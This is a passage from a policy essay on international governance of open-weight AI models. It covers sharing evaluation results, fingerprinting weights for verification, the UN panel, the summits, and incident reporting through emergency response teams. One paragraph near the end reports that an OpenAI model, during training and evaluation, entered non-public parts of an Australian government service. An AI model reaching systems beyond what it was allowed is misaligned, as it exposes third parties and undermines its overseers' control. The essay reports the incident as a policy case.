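Governments can safely share some information about open-weight models that would be risky to share about closed ones. A test score for an unreleased closed model reveals how far ahead a company is, but the other government could learn most of what a public model's score reveals by testing the model itself. American export controls also generally do not apply to information that is already public, so officials and researchers should face fewer legal problems when discussing a downloadable model than a secret one.

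Hacking tests are harder to share because a realistic set of hacking tasks can also be used to train a model. Training on such tasks is what made GLM-5.3 so much better than its predecessor. Two rivals could each write their own tasks to a shared specification. The results would be less precise, but neither side would give the other training material for its next model.

Research on verification could help with the problem of timing. Suppose Moonshot opened a hosted version of its next model to foreign testers and, on the same day, published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. When the weights were released, anyone could check them against the fingerprint. A match would show that Moonshot had not swapped the files after testing began, but testers would still have to repeat a few of their tests on the download to check whether the hosted service had been running those files. If the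 scores agreed, a suspicious government could put much more trust in results from the hosted period.

### The United Nations and the AI summits

Two governments can't represent everyone who downloads a model. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence for governments, but do not tell them what to do. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

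Governments and other groups meet at the Dialogue to discuss policy, and the Assembly chose open AI models as one of the subjects. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. A yearly meeting is useful for hearing from countries that otherwise have no say, but it is too slow to respond to a particular model. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model just after one meeting will probably be in a downloadable open model before the next.

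The panel looks more useful here. It could explain how reliable a particular test result is, or report how often attackers actually use open-weight models. The Chinese and American governments would find it harder to dismiss a finding from 40 experts from many countries than one from each other's testing institutes. But the panel could not make either government act on the finding, and the American vote suggests that the United States may not want to.

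The AI summits have produced little on the dangers of open weights. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration adopted at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it is not binding and sets no limits on release. It presents open-source AI mostly as a way to spread useful applications and adapt them to local needs, "where appropriate". This is probably about as much as so many countries could agree on, since many came to the summit to get more access to AI rather than to restrict it.

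A stronger global agreement looks unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Many developing countries may find it attractive, but the United States has little reason to join a body that its main rival designed and would host.

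### Countries without large laboratories

Most governments will never train a frontier model, and for them open weights are often the best way to get one. Open weights give them the low cost and control that attract other users, and they can keep using a downloaded model, such as Qwen, even if relations with the developer's country go bad. A service that depends on another government's permission can be withdrawn, as happened in June when Anthropic switched off two models after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access.

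Such governments therefore have good reason to fear an agreement between the United States and China that restricts releases. Both would keep their own models, which are the most powerful, and everyone else would have to ask for access. Anyone who wants common thresholds to last will have to offer the other countries something, such as supervised access to withheld models for their hospitals and security teams.

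But the same countries are often poorly equipped to deal with misuse. Few can afford the hardware to test the largest models, and experienced testers can earn far more at a company. Their hospitals and utilities may run old software that nobody has time to fix. Their governments may not even find out that an attack involved AI. A 24-country study that the World Internet Conference published in November 2026 found stable reporting of incidents and near misses in only about a quarter of cases.

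The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and China's internet regulator helps host its yearly summit in Wuzhen. China gains from appearing to speak for countries that American companies neglect, so its reports deserve the same caution as American ones about Chinese models. Twenty-four countries are also only about an eighth of the UN's members. Still, the finding is believable, because the OECD published its common reporting form only in 2025 and even rich countries have barely begun to collect reports of near misses.

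Countries could improve reporting through the computer emergency response teams that most of them already have. These teams collect reports of cyberattacks, pass on warnings, and have exchanged information across borders for decades. A team in Nairobi, for example, could add a few questions about AI to its existing form and send the answers to whoever can identify the model. This would cost much less than founding an AI institute, and hospitals could keep reporting to the same place.

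A bilateral channel can also leave out richer countries. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual patient's records. Under the September agreement, the United States might have told China about such an event, but the published texts would not have required either country to tell Australia.

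China and the United States could share alerts about open-weight models with other countries without a new treaty. They could send each alert to those countries' emergency response teams within a day or two, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Those countries could also send alerts to China and the United States. For example, an attack on a clinic in Kenya may be the first sign of a dangerous derivative model, and both governments would want to hear about it before someone attacked them in the same way.
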